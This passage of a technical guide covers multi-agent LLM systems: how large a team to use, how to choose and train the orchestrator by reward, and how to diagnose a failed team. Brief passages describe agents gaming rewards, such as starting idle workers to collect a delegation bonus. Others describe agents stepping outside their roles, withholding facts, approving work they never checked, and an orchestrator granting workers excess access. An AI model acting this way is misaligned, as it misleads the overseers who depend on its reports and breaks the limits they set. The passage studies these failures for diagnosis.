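The ceiling also depends on the very small budget in Kim and colleagues' trials, which averaged 4,800 tokens each. One agent taking 7.2 turns could use about 670 tokens per turn, but ten agents taking 157 turns would have only about 31 per turn, barely enough for a sentence and too few to run a large team. A single filings worker in the purchase example reads 80,000 tokens. A designer should work out how many tokens each worker needs and divide the total budget by that number. A budget of 1 million tokens would cover at most twelve workers at 80,000 each, before counting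 the orchestrator.

Their other measure is message density, $c$, the number of messages agents exchange per turn. They relate it to the success rate $S$ as follows:

$$S = 0.73 + 0.28\ln(c)$$

Success reportedly levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. Only three layouts exchanged messages, so it is easy to compare the formula with all three.

| Layout | Messages per turn | Turns | Messages per task | Predicted success | Actual success |
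|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 0.41 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 0.480 | 0.477 |
| Star | 0.39 | 27.7 | 10.8 | 0.466 | 0.463 |
| Star with peer links | 0.24 | 44.3 | 10.6 | 0.330 | 0.452 |

The formula is close for two layouts but 12 percentage points too low for the star with peer links. Multiplying density by turns gives about 11 messages per task in all three layouts. The star with peer links has a lower density only because its agents took more turns. Because the number of messages hardly varied, the experiment can't show the point at which more messages stop helping. The formula can't identify that point either, because a logarithm never levels off.

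Kim and colleagues also tested team size directly, with one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier in the discussion layout, and in a star layout its gains shrank beyond five agents. Two older models can't establish a general rule, but a best result with seven agents contradicts a hard ceiling at three or four. The researchers call the behaviour of larger groups an open question. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, presents the 45% threshold as a practical rule for choosing a layout and doesn't mention a limit on team size.

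### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Larger teams can work when nobody has to read everything. The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, used 27 million tokens, or 600,000 per agent, which is 125 times what Kim and colleagues gave an entire team. The agents were still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run, and some had built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw.

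The task suited a large team because its parts were almost independent. If one agent missed a flaw, another could still find a different one. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and real, so no orchestrator had to read every finding and issue the next brief.

Anthropic didn't compare the group with smaller groups, so the result doesn't show that 45 was a good number. It did compare the group with isolated agents, which did about as well per token in the same folders. The model also made a large difference. The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while one running on Opus 4.8 found 41.

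The similarity of agents that run on the same model also limits what extra workers add. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code exactly the same name. This matters most when several workers answer the same question. If their errors have a correlation of $c$, averaging the estimates of $n$ workers is only as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + c(n-1)}$$

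independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty workers are worth about four independent ones, and no number of workers is worth more than five. Extra workers are more useful when each has its own documents to read.

Similar behaviour can also overload resources the agents share. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

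### A searchable board with 128 agents

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how far a team can grow if each agent reads only a small part of what the others write. Their system, ScaleMAS, has no orchestrator. Agents publish short findings on a shared board, citing the earlier findings they used. An agent reads the board by searching it, and each search returns at most a fixed number of findings, however many the board holds.

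The search ranks findings by how well they match and by how often other agents have built on them. Each new reference moves a finding's weight part of the way towards 1, and the weight declines over time:

$$s \leftarrow s + \alpha(1-s), \qquad s \leftarrow \gamma s$$

When the researchers removed this weight and ranked findings only by matching words, the success rate with eight agents fell from 60.0% to 40.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, the web research test that Kim and colleagues also used.

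Most of the tests used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. On BrowseComp-Plus, the success rate rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. On software repairs, the gains stopped after eight agents. On mathematical proofs, most of the improvement came with the first sixteen agents, and the success rate was still just below 60% with 128. Results improved at every doubling up to 128 agents on only one task, in which agents looked for 20 contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. With 128 agents, they found 50.9% of the contradictions.

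The scoring probably helped the larger groups on that last task, because Qi and colleagues didn't penalize false reports. But it can't explain the whole result, since groups using two other methods never found more than 7% under the same rules. In one of these methods, every agent read everything the others produced. On BrowseComp-Plus, that method's token use rose from 5.6 million with two agents to 48.5 million with sixteen, while its success rate stayed between 28% and 32%.

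Kim and colleagues' turn formula predicts that eight agents will need about 20 times as many turns as one agent. In ScaleMAS, eight agents needed only 5.4 times as many on BrowseComp-Plus because they could use findings that other agents had already published. Turns per agent fell from 304 with one agent to 205 with eight.

Agents did more reading in the larger group, though. On the contradiction task with Claude Sonnet 5, an agent searched the board 12 times on average when it worked alone and 65 times in a group of eight. ScaleMAS limits how much an agent reads per search but not how often it searches, so an agent's context window can still fill up in a larger team.

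About half or more of the gain over independent agents came from reading each other's work, at least on three of the four tasks. With four agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the success rate was 38.0% without a board, 46.8% when each agent could search only its own notes, and 55.1% when all agents could search everything. Searchable notes therefore helped even when agents couldn't read each other's.

These results apply less directly to orchestrated systems. Qi and colleagues included only one, AOrchestra, and its orchestrator chose how many workers to start, so they didn't measure how performance changes as workers are added. AOrchestra scored lower than ScaleMAS at a similar cost. It also lost more than half its score when every agent, including the orchestrator, had a 20% chance of dropping out at each step. That test is harsh, because a program can often retry a failed call to the orchestrator.

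An orchestrator could still use a similar board. Workers would store their full findings there and send the orchestrator only a line or two, and it would search the board when it needed details. A search that returned five findings of up to 1,024 tokens each would add at most 5,120 tokens, whether the board held 200 findings or 20,000. As with page references, the short reports would have to give the orchestrator a reason to search the board.

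### Setting the size of a team

The following steps assume that the designer has already found that a team does better than one agent.

1. Count the parts of the task that workers can do independently. Olsen and Goodrich call the point at which more robots have nothing useful to do "task saturation". With twelve contracts and one worker for each, a thirteenth worker would be idle.
2. Run a trial with three workers. Record how long each runs between reports, how long the orchestrator takes to answer, how many reports each worker sends and how long they are. Note how many tokens each worker uses.
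3. Calculate the time limit and take about three-quarters of it.
4. Decide how much of the orchestrator's context window the reports may fill, perhaps half. Divide that by the tokens that one worker's reports take up over the whole run.
5. Divide the token budget, after setting aside the orchestrator's share, by what one worker needs.
6. Start with the smallest of these four numbers. Then test half as many workers on the same tasks with the same total budget, and keep the smaller team if the difference is within the range of chance.

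Suppose the manufacturer's trial gives the figures used above, with 240 seconds per run and 20 seconds per answer. Each worker uses 80,000 tokens and sends three reports of 1,500 tokens. The task allows a large team because there are more than 40 documents to read. Time limits the team to 13 workers, or about 10 after the allowance for waiting. Half of a 200,000-token window holds the reports of 22 workers. A budget of 1 million tokens for the workers allows 12.

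Time is therefore the tightest limit, and the manufacturer could start with ten workers. It should then run the same past purchases with five. If five workers find the same important facts, the other five only add cost and more chances to miss a connection between two facts. If ten do better, the manufacturer can consider a larger team, but only after reducing the time the orchestrator spends on each report.

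### Signs of a saturated orchestrator

An overloaded orchestrator can skim or ignore a report and still write a fluent recommendation, and it may not produce an error message. The trace is a better place to look for problems.

| What the trace shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Finished reports wait longer and longer for an answer | The orchestrator has run out of time | Use fewer workers or give them longer assignments |
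| Later briefs repeat finished work or omit facts from earlier reports | The orchestrator has too much text in its context window | Shorten the reports, then consider sub-leads |
| The orchestrator stops sending back incomplete reports | It is short of time or has too much to read | Use fewer workers, or give the checking to a separate agent |
| Workers have no assignment while the orchestrator is idle | The task has no more independent parts | Remove workers |
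| Workers keep repeating the same request to a shared tool | The tool is overloaded | Limit how often each worker may ask |
| A larger team uses more tokens but solves no more tasks | Any of these | Return to the last size that helped |

Olsen and Wood's way of measuring fan-out also works for a team that is already running. They gave an operator more robots than anyone could manage and counted, at regular intervals, how many were active. If a team has twenty workers but only twelve are running on average, while the rest wait for an answer, the orchestrator can keep about twelve busy. The count should leave out workers that are running but making no progress, and someone has to read part of the trace to identify them.

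Counting active workers doesn't show whether the orchestrator used their reports. To test that, the manufacturer could put the 35% customer in one of the first reports to arrive and the cancellation clause in one of the last, then repeat the run with five, ten and twenty workers. If the orchestrator connects the two facts in its recommendation when it has five workers but usually fails to when it has twenty, it has more to read than it can use.

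## Choosing or training the model that orchestrates

A designer who can't afford the best model for every agent has to decide whether to spend more on the orchestrator or on the workers. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute about 68% of their teams' failures to the orchestrator and the rest to the workers. Kim and colleagues, however, found that teams with weak orchestrators and strong workers did slightly better than the reverse. These findings can both be true, because the agent that causes most of the failures isn't always the one whose replacement would prevent the most failures.

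### Counting mistakes and swapping models

Zhu and colleagues built four agent teams, for research reports, programming, web browsing and document search. GPT-4o was the orchestrator in all four, and the workers ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-4. The researchers classified each failure by hand, attributing bad plans and tasks sent to the wrong worker to the orchestrator, and misused tools to the worker. The orchestrator's share of failures was highest, at 79%, in document search, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Workers had the most trouble in web browsing, with broken image links and unexpected pages, but even there they caused only 36.2% of the failures.

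These percentages depend on human judgement. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, consider tracing failures by hand inefficient and impossible to scale. Zhu and colleagues don't say in their method description how many people classified the failures or how often they agreed. They acknowledge a bias against the orchestrator, which can often repair a worker's error but adds to its own work by doing so. They think this partly explains why it appears to fail more.

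Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. In each team, one orchestrator directed three workers on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test. The table shows how many questions each team solved.

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
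| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |

Strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator in every row, but only by two to five questions. Over all 300 attempts, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 11 if the attempts are independent. The test also replaced three workers at a time but only one orchestrator. For both reasons, it is weak evidence that workers matter more than the orchestrator.

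The last column is calculated from differences that Kim and colleagues publish. These give 43 for the all-Claude team, but a chart in the same paper gives 32. A weaker orchestrator raised that team's score by ten questions if 32 is right, but lowered it by one if 43 is right.

Mixing models may also hurt performance, even when all of them are strong. A team with a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator and GPT-5 workers solved only 17 questions, fewer than any other star in the test.

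An invented example shows how the two studies can agree. Suppose the manufacturer's team gets 60 of 100 past purchases wrong, 40 through the orchestrator's mistakes and 20 through the workers'. A stronger orchestrator might avoid 10 of its 40 mistakes. Stronger workers might avoid 10 of their 20 and also prevent 6 of the orchestrator's by writing clearer reports, for a total of 16. Stronger workers would then be the better upgrade, even though the orchestrator causes two-thirds of the failures.

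Upgrading the workers costs more than upgrading the orchestrator. In the ten-worker team from the previous section, the workers use 800,000 tokens, while the orchestrator reads 45,000 tokens of reports. If the strong model costs five times as much per token, upgrading only the orchestrator raises the cost by about 21%, ignoring repeated processing and the briefs. Upgrading only the workers makes the run nearly five times as expensive. On a tight budget, it makes sense to try the stronger orchestrator first, even if stronger workers would help a little more.

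### Twenty-five orchestrators with the same workers

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the workers the same and tried about 25 models as orchestrator. The seven workers had different tools and ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The system attempted 679 tasks and could take up to 20 steps on each.

The researchers built the tasks backwards from questions with known answers. One task began with the question "What year was the director of The White Ribbon born?" To answer it, the team of agents had to recognise the film from a poster, name the director and find his year of birth. The researchers added a last step, putting the film on a playlist, to involve another worker. They wrote the tool results in advance so a program could check each step against a stored answer.

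A task counted as complete only if every step was right. The recovery score in the table measures how well the orchestrator chose what to do after a deliberately inserted error, such as a network timeout.

| Orchestrator | Steps right | Tasks completed | Recovery score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 44.1% | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.9% | 29.7% | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8% | 29.3% | 97.2 |
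| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 11.7% | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.6% | 7.4% | 25.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most steps right of any model but completed far fewer tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The better choice depends on whether a partly correct run is useful. A person could finish a half-complete search for contracts, but a purchase recommendation that misses one decisive clause may be worse than none.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its ability as an orchestrator. GPT-5 scores 71 on the general scale that Kim and colleagues use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 55, but GPT-5 did much worse than Claude as an orchestrator. GPT-5 was still good at part of the job, choosing how to recover from an error.

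### How undecided the orchestrator is

Zhu and colleagues explain these results with scheduling entropy, a measure of how undecided an orchestrator is about which worker to call next. If it would call worker $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose the orchestrator in the purchase example would call the legal worker with a probability of 50%, the filings worker with 25% and the news worker with 25%. Then

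$$H = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy is 0 if the orchestrator is certain to call one particular worker, and 2 bits if it is equally likely to call any of four workers. With seven workers, the maximum is $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits.

High entropy isn't always a problem. At the start of the purchase, all four workers have something to do and their order doesn't matter, so an orchestrator can reasonably choose among them with equal probability, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. An orchestrator with an entropy of 0 puts all its probability on one worker, which may be the wrong one.

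Zhu and colleagues propose that entropy changes over a run according to this equation:

$$\bar H(t) = A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t + \phi) + \beta \ln(t+1) + H_0$$

The first term is an oscillation that fades as the orchestrator settles on a way to solve the task. $A$ sets the size of the swings, $\gamma$ how quickly they fade, $\omega$ how often they occur and $\phi$ where in the cycle they start. The logarithm represents the growing history, which is supposed to make each choice harder, and $\beta$ measures how sensitive the orchestrator is to that history. $H_0$ is the uncertainty that remains regardless of the task.

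Zhu and colleagues fit the equation's six adjustable parameters to average entropy over six steps. A curve this flexible can follow almost any six averages, so a close fit is little evidence that the explanation is right. They report no comparison with a simpler curve, such as the logarithm alone.

Zhu and colleagues derive the equation by treating the orchestrator's choices as a wave packet and its attention to earlier text as momentum. These are analogies, and the experiments don't test them. Some of the fitted values are also hard to interpret. They describe $A$ as the initial entropy and report 8.42 for GPT-4.1, three times the maximum for seven workers. A high $A$ should indicate erratic exploration, but they praise GPT-4.1 for its balance.

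Another problem is that, in one analysis, Zhu and colleagues measure entropy by pooling all the models' choices at each step, so differences between tasks can look like uncertainty. At the first step, one worker received 67.7% of the calls and another 30.0%, while by the sixth step no worker received more than 21.6%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as growing uncertainty. But if half the tasks need a programmer at step four and the other half need a web search, the pooled choices have an entropy of 1 bit even when every orchestrator is certain.

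In a longer, 12-step test, entropy and success had a correlation of −0.73. Later steps are usually harder and offer more reasonable choices, so this correlation could appear even if indecision caused no failures.

In one of their experiments, replacing the workers' results with correct evidence reduced the fitted size of the swings from 3.16 to 0.49, and adding misleading signals raised it to 9.85. Unreliable reports from workers may therefore cause much of what looks like indecision in the orchestrator. That would help explain why stronger workers could improve a team whose orchestrator makes most of the mistakes.

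The success rate at each step is also easier to use than entropy. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as orchestrator, accuracy fell from 92% at the first step to 22% at the second, so a designer could read the second brief in a few traces to look for the cause.

### Private reasoning

Zhu and colleagues found that orchestrators did better with less private reasoning, the thinking tokens a model writes before it acts. When they lowered GPT-5's reasoning effort from high to low, its share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%, and it used about 69% fewer tokens. Qwen3-Max also did better without private reasoning, getting 41.3% of steps right.

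They call this the "reasoning trap" and suggest that the model's own reasoning competes for attention with the user's request, the instructions and the workers' reports. This is plausible because an orchestrator has an unusual amount to read. But the experiment changed only the amount of reasoning, so it can't show that competition for attention caused the difference.

Another explanation is that a model that reasons at length may be more likely to look for reasons to check intermediate results, even though the orchestrator is instructed to treat them as true and create checking tasks only if there is a clear sign of an error. In this test, the tool results were prepared in advance and an extra check would usually waste a step. In the purchase example, the same check might catch a worker that had read an outdated contract.

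Reasoning also explains only a small part of GPT-5's poor result. At low effort, it was still 23 percentage points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons privately and completed the most tasks. The finding is a good reason to try a lower setting, which takes no new code and may save money, but not to exclude reasoning models.

### Choosing among newer models

None of the orchestrators that Zhu and colleagues tested is newer than 2025, and all of them chose from a fixed list of seven workers. *SwarmBench* (2026), by contrast, describes teams in which the orchestrator creates each worker during the run and sets its role, model, tools and brief. An orchestrator that chooses well among ready-made workers may still create too many or give them the wrong tools, so Zhu and colleagues' ranking isn't a reliable guide to choosing an orchestrator for this kind of team.

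Newer models may also respond differently to reasoning effort. The designer can test this by running a single model at different effort levels on the intended tasks. A ranking of different models doesn't isolate the effect of effort, because the models differ in many other ways.

Saving the workers' reports lets a designer compare orchestrators without rerunning the workers. The manufacturer could run its ten workers once on each past purchase, give the same reports to every candidate orchestrator, and compare the recommendations. Each comparison would take about 45,000 tokens of reading instead of another 800,000 tokens of work. The results would show which model connects the large customer with the right to cancel, and whether that model does better at high or low reasoning effort.

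Saved reports can't be used to compare how well orchestrators write briefs or ask follow-up questions, because the workers have already finished. The two best candidates should therefore also direct live runs, where the manufacturer can test each with both cheap and expensive workers. If a better orchestrator helps only when the workers are strong, testing one upgrade at a time would miss that benefit.

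### Training by reward

Most developers turn a general model into an orchestrator by writing instructions for it. They can also train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the decisions it made in attempts that scored well. Those decisions include how to split the task, how many workers to start and when to stop.

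The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method compares each attempt $j$ with the average of $m$ attempts at the same task:

$$\text{advantage}_j = R_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} R_k$$

If one of four attempts at the purchase question succeeds, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and each of the others has −0.25.

Every decision in the successful attempt gets the same 0.75, even a useless one, such as a brief that made the news worker repeat another worker's search. Over enough attempts, useless briefs should turn up as often in failures as in successes, so they should gain no credit overall. But a run with ten workers contains hundreds of decisions, so this can take a very large number of attempts.

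A trainer can divide the credit more precisely by repeating runs without one of the workers. Suppose the team is right 60% of the time, but only 20% without the legal worker and 58% without the news worker. The legal worker gets 40 points of credit and the news worker gets 2. This method requires many extra runs, and when two workers find the same fact, neither gets credit for it because removing either one makes no difference.

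Training the workers at the same time would make credit even harder to assign. If a vague brief fails early in training and succeeds later, the trainer can't tell whether the orchestrator handled the result better or the worker learned to guess what the brief meant. Keeping the workers fixed removes this uncertainty and avoids the cost of training them. But the orchestrator then learns to direct those particular workers and may do worse when the developer replaces them.

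### Training the workers instead

*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes the reverse arrangement. The main agent stays fixed, and developers train the agents that serve it, which may search, build up a memory or plan. One such system, QAgent, trains a search agent with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(q, D) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is a question, $D$ is the set of documents the search agent returns, $G$ is the fixed model that reads them, and $a$ is the correct answer. The search agent earns the reward only if the fixed model can answer correctly from those documents.

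Rewarding workers based on the final recommendation might reduce the loss of facts between them and the orchestrator. A filings worker trained this way would gain by mentioning the 35% customer, even if that figure looked ordinary in the filings. The training would have to include the legal worker's report, because the customer's share matters only in combination with the right to cancel. It would also need to cover many different purchases. Otherwise the worker might learn to mention large customers every time and still leave out the next unexpected fact.

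### Why a model may learn not to delegate

An orchestrator trained with rewards can end up doing all the work itself. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks alone. At first it writes poor briefs, so it solves only 35% when it delegates, although with practice it could reach 70%. Early in training, attempts that delegate score below average, so the model learns to delegate less. It then has fewer chances to learn to write good briefs, and may never reach 70%.

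The trainer can add a temporary bonus for delegating:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda B$$

$B$ is 1 when the model uses workers and 0 when it doesn't. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.2, delegating earns 0.55 on average and working alone earns 0.50, so the model keeps practising delegation. The trainer then lowers $\lambda$ to zero so that the reward depends only on the result.

While the bonus lasts, the model can collect it by starting workers that have nothing useful to do. A measure of time can discourage this. For each round $r$, it adds the orchestrator's steps $o_r$ to the steps of the slowest worker:

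$$T = \sum_r \left(o_r + \max_i w_{ir}\right)$$

If the orchestrator takes 5 steps and four workers take 20 each, the workers take 80 steps in total, but $T$ is only 5 + 20 = 25. If one worker takes 77 steps and the other three take one each, the total is still 80, but $T$ is 5 + 77 = 82. Rewarding a low $T$ therefore favours dividing the work evenly rather than starting three workers that do almost nothing.

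An orchestrator that learns not to delegate is sometimes right. For example, a well-trained one would handle the payroll repair from the earlier section alone. To find out whether a model has learned when to delegate or has lost the ability to, a developer can test it on tasks where a team is known to help, such as financial analysis, and on tasks where a team makes results worse, such as crafting in Minecraft. A model with good judgement should use workers for the first kind of task and do the second kind itself.

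### Kimi's trained swarm

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a commercial orchestrator trained in this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls it the most openly documented industrial case it reviewed. Moonshot calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. According to the survey, K2.5 can direct up to 100 workers over 1,500 coordinated steps. It also uses a measure called "critical steps" to distinguish real parallel progress from runs padded with extra workers.

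Moonshot reports up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. According to the survey, this is a product description, not a reproducible training result, and outsiders can't fully reproduce K2.5's training either.

These figures are upper limits and don't measure how well the teams perform. If a run reached both limits, each K2.5 worker would have about 15 steps and each K2.6 worker about 13, so the larger team would have more workers but not longer assignments. Measuring the benefit of the training requires comparing the same model before and after training, with the same workers and budget.

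### Whether training will replace prompted roles

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that developers would soon stop writing roles and team sizes into prompts. Its main example was Anthropic's prompt for Claude's Research feature, which fixed the agents' roles and the number of workers. Epoch expected training to make such instructions unnecessary, as it had done with "let's think step by step", a phrase people once added to prompts to make models reason.

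Epoch's stronger argument is that an orchestrator can read the task before assigning roles, whereas a developer who writes the roles in advance doesn't know what the next task will contain. In the purchase example, an orchestrator that sees twelve short contracts and thirty long filings could assign one worker to the contracts and several to the filings. A fixed prompt would assign one worker to each subject regardless of how much there was to read.

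Epoch also predicted that laboratories might, within a year or two, announce models trained to coordinate with each other. Kimi K2.5 fits that prediction and appeared less than a year later. The claim that rigid designs will disappear has less support. Claude Code still lets developers define roles. A company with a few hundred tasks of its own can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon but would struggle to train an orchestrator on so few examples.

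Epoch mentions two obstacles: customers may prefer a cheaper answer to a better one, and teams help less when the parts of a task need a lot of shared context. It believes most economically valuable work can be divided into parts that need little shared context, but calls the proportion an open question. Training could improve how an orchestrator divides work, but the steps of a payroll repair would still depend on each other.

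Some roles should also stay fixed, however good the orchestrator becomes. An orchestrator that can choose each worker's tools could give one worker access to both the web and the manufacturer's confidential plans. Rewarding correct answers might even encourage this, because a worker with more access can answer more questions. The program that runs the team should therefore prevent the orchestrator from giving any worker both kinds of access.

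## Finding the cause when a team fails

When a team gives a wrong answer, its developers must decide whether to change a brief, a worker's tools, the orchestrator's instructions or a model. An ordinary program often stops with an error where it went wrong. But *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. Developers can look for the cause by reading the trace, or by changing one thing and running the team again. Reading takes fewer resources, but even the best automated readers of 2026 pick the wrong step more than half the time.

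### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of failures that later studies use as a reference. Six experts first read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks, without deciding beforehand what to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, covering 15 traces in total.

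In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most traces lack most kinds of failure, so two annotators who nearly always write "absent" will usually agree. OpenAI's o1 model, which labelled the full collection, matched the experts on 94% of labels but had a kappa of only 0.77. Those two figures imply that chance would have produced about 74% agreement.

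The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The shares below add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures found, and one trace can contain several failures. Each group total is the sum of the individual shares in that group.

| Group | What the agent does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
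| | Repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loses part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Doesn't ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information that others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
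| Checking (23.5%) | Ends the work too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing, or only part of the result | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |

### How far the shares apply

An earlier version of the paper used about 200 traces and put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. It also called the first group "specification issues". The old figures still appear, for instance in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), so anyone quoting MAST should say which version they used.

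Putting a failure in the "system design" category doesn't show that the design caused it. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may break a requirement because of the team's design, the user's request or the limits of the model. When they ran the MetaGPT framework on the same programming tasks with two models, GPT-4o had 39% fewer failures in this category than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the design was the same.

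The shares are also weak evidence about orchestrated teams in particular, because only two of the seven frameworks have a star layout, and they supplied 225 traces, or 14%. In one of them, a team built on the AppWorld benchmark, agents often ended the work too early. Cemri and colleagues suggest that this may be because a star without a fixed workflow has no obvious finishing point.

All the models in the collection, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, are now old. Later work supports MAST's list of failures more than the share it assigns to each. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM Research to apply the list to agents that handle faults in computer systems. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) still found MAST a strong baseline, but recommends deriving a list from each team's traces, because a general list can't include that team's tools and roles.

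Finding the cause of a team's failures may take less reading than it seems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that a fixed team often fails in the same few ways. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 17 broad categories and 26 detailed ones. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the broad categories and 81% of the detailed ones, but finding all 26 took the whole collection.

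Poor information sharing was among the rarest labels in that study, as it is in MAST. But an annotator can notice it only by comparing everything a worker read with what it reported. In Li and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, unshared facts were the main reason groups chose wrongly, so counts made by reading traces may be much too low.

### Five failures in the purchase team

Repeating a step is the most common failure on the list, but it often only wastes tokens and is easy to see in a trace. The failures in the invented examples below are more dangerous under an orchestrator because each produces a message that looks acceptable.

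Suppose the filings worker was told not to value the company but ends its report with "At eight times earnings, the asking price is fair." It has stepped outside its role, and the orchestrator may repeat the judgement as if a specialist had made it. In ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model.

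The same worker might write "The company has more than 200 customers" and leave out that one of them brings in 35% of revenue. The orchestrator needs that fact, and the sentence, though true, suggests that revenue doesn't depend heavily on any one customer.

The legal worker finds two versions of the contract with the largest customer, Northway Foods. It reads the older one without asking which is in force, and reports, "Northway has no right to cancel." The orchestrator can't tell from this report that there are two versions.

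After reading nine of the twelve contracts, the legal worker sends an interim report. The orchestrator replies "Thank you, I now have enough for the recommendation" and ends the run. The three unread contracts don't appear anywhere in the result.

Finally, a reviewer that never opened the referenced pages approves the recommendation with "All sections are present and every figure has a page reference". Cemri and colleagues found many checks like this one. In one case, agents approved a chess program because it compiled, although it didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6% on a test of 30 small programs.

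### Naming the agent and the step

MAST describes what went wrong in a run. Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent and the step that caused the failure. The usual definition of the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction alone would have saved the run:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{the run succeeds if step } t \text{ is corrected}\,\}$$

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 teams in a dataset called Who&When and labeled the agent and step responsible for each. They then tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and step: reading the whole trace at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

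Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran these three methods and seven newer ones on 2026 models and added their own, *CoLFA*. It works backwards from the final answer, looking for handovers between agents and for distinctive numbers, names and quotations that occur in more than one step. It then gives the model a detailed record of the connected steps and a short overview of the rest. The table shows the paper's results with GLM-5.3-Flash on Who&When and on LongRCA, a newer collection of longer traces.

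| | Who&When | LongRCA |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 184 | 1,140 |
| Average number of steps | 22 | 156 |
| Did the model receive the right answer to the task? | Yes | No |
| Names the right agent | 66.3% | 52.3% |
| Names the right step | 46.7% | 23.6% |
| Comes within five steps | – | 36.2% |

These were the highest step accuracies in the comparison for that model. On Who&When, the lead over the next method was only four runs out of 184, which could be chance. CoLFA also used the fewest tokens. On Who&When it used about 7,100 per run, slightly fewer than the 8,200 of the next most efficient method, but on LongRCA it used 22,000 against 52,300.

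Newer models don't solve the problem by themselves. Who&When includes 58 failed runs by hand-designed teams, averaging 52 steps. Each of three 2026 models found the right step in only two of these runs when it read the whole trace at once. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead narrows the search to part of the trace before looking for the step, which improved step accuracy by up to 24%. *AgenTracer* trains a small model for the task and reports better results than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

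### Why the step is harder to find

A random guess at which of five agents caused a failure is right 20% of the time, while a random guess at which of 156 steps caused it is right 0.6% of the time. Some agents are also more likely to be at fault than others. In the teams that Zhu and colleagues studied, always blaming the orchestrator would have been right about 68% of the time.
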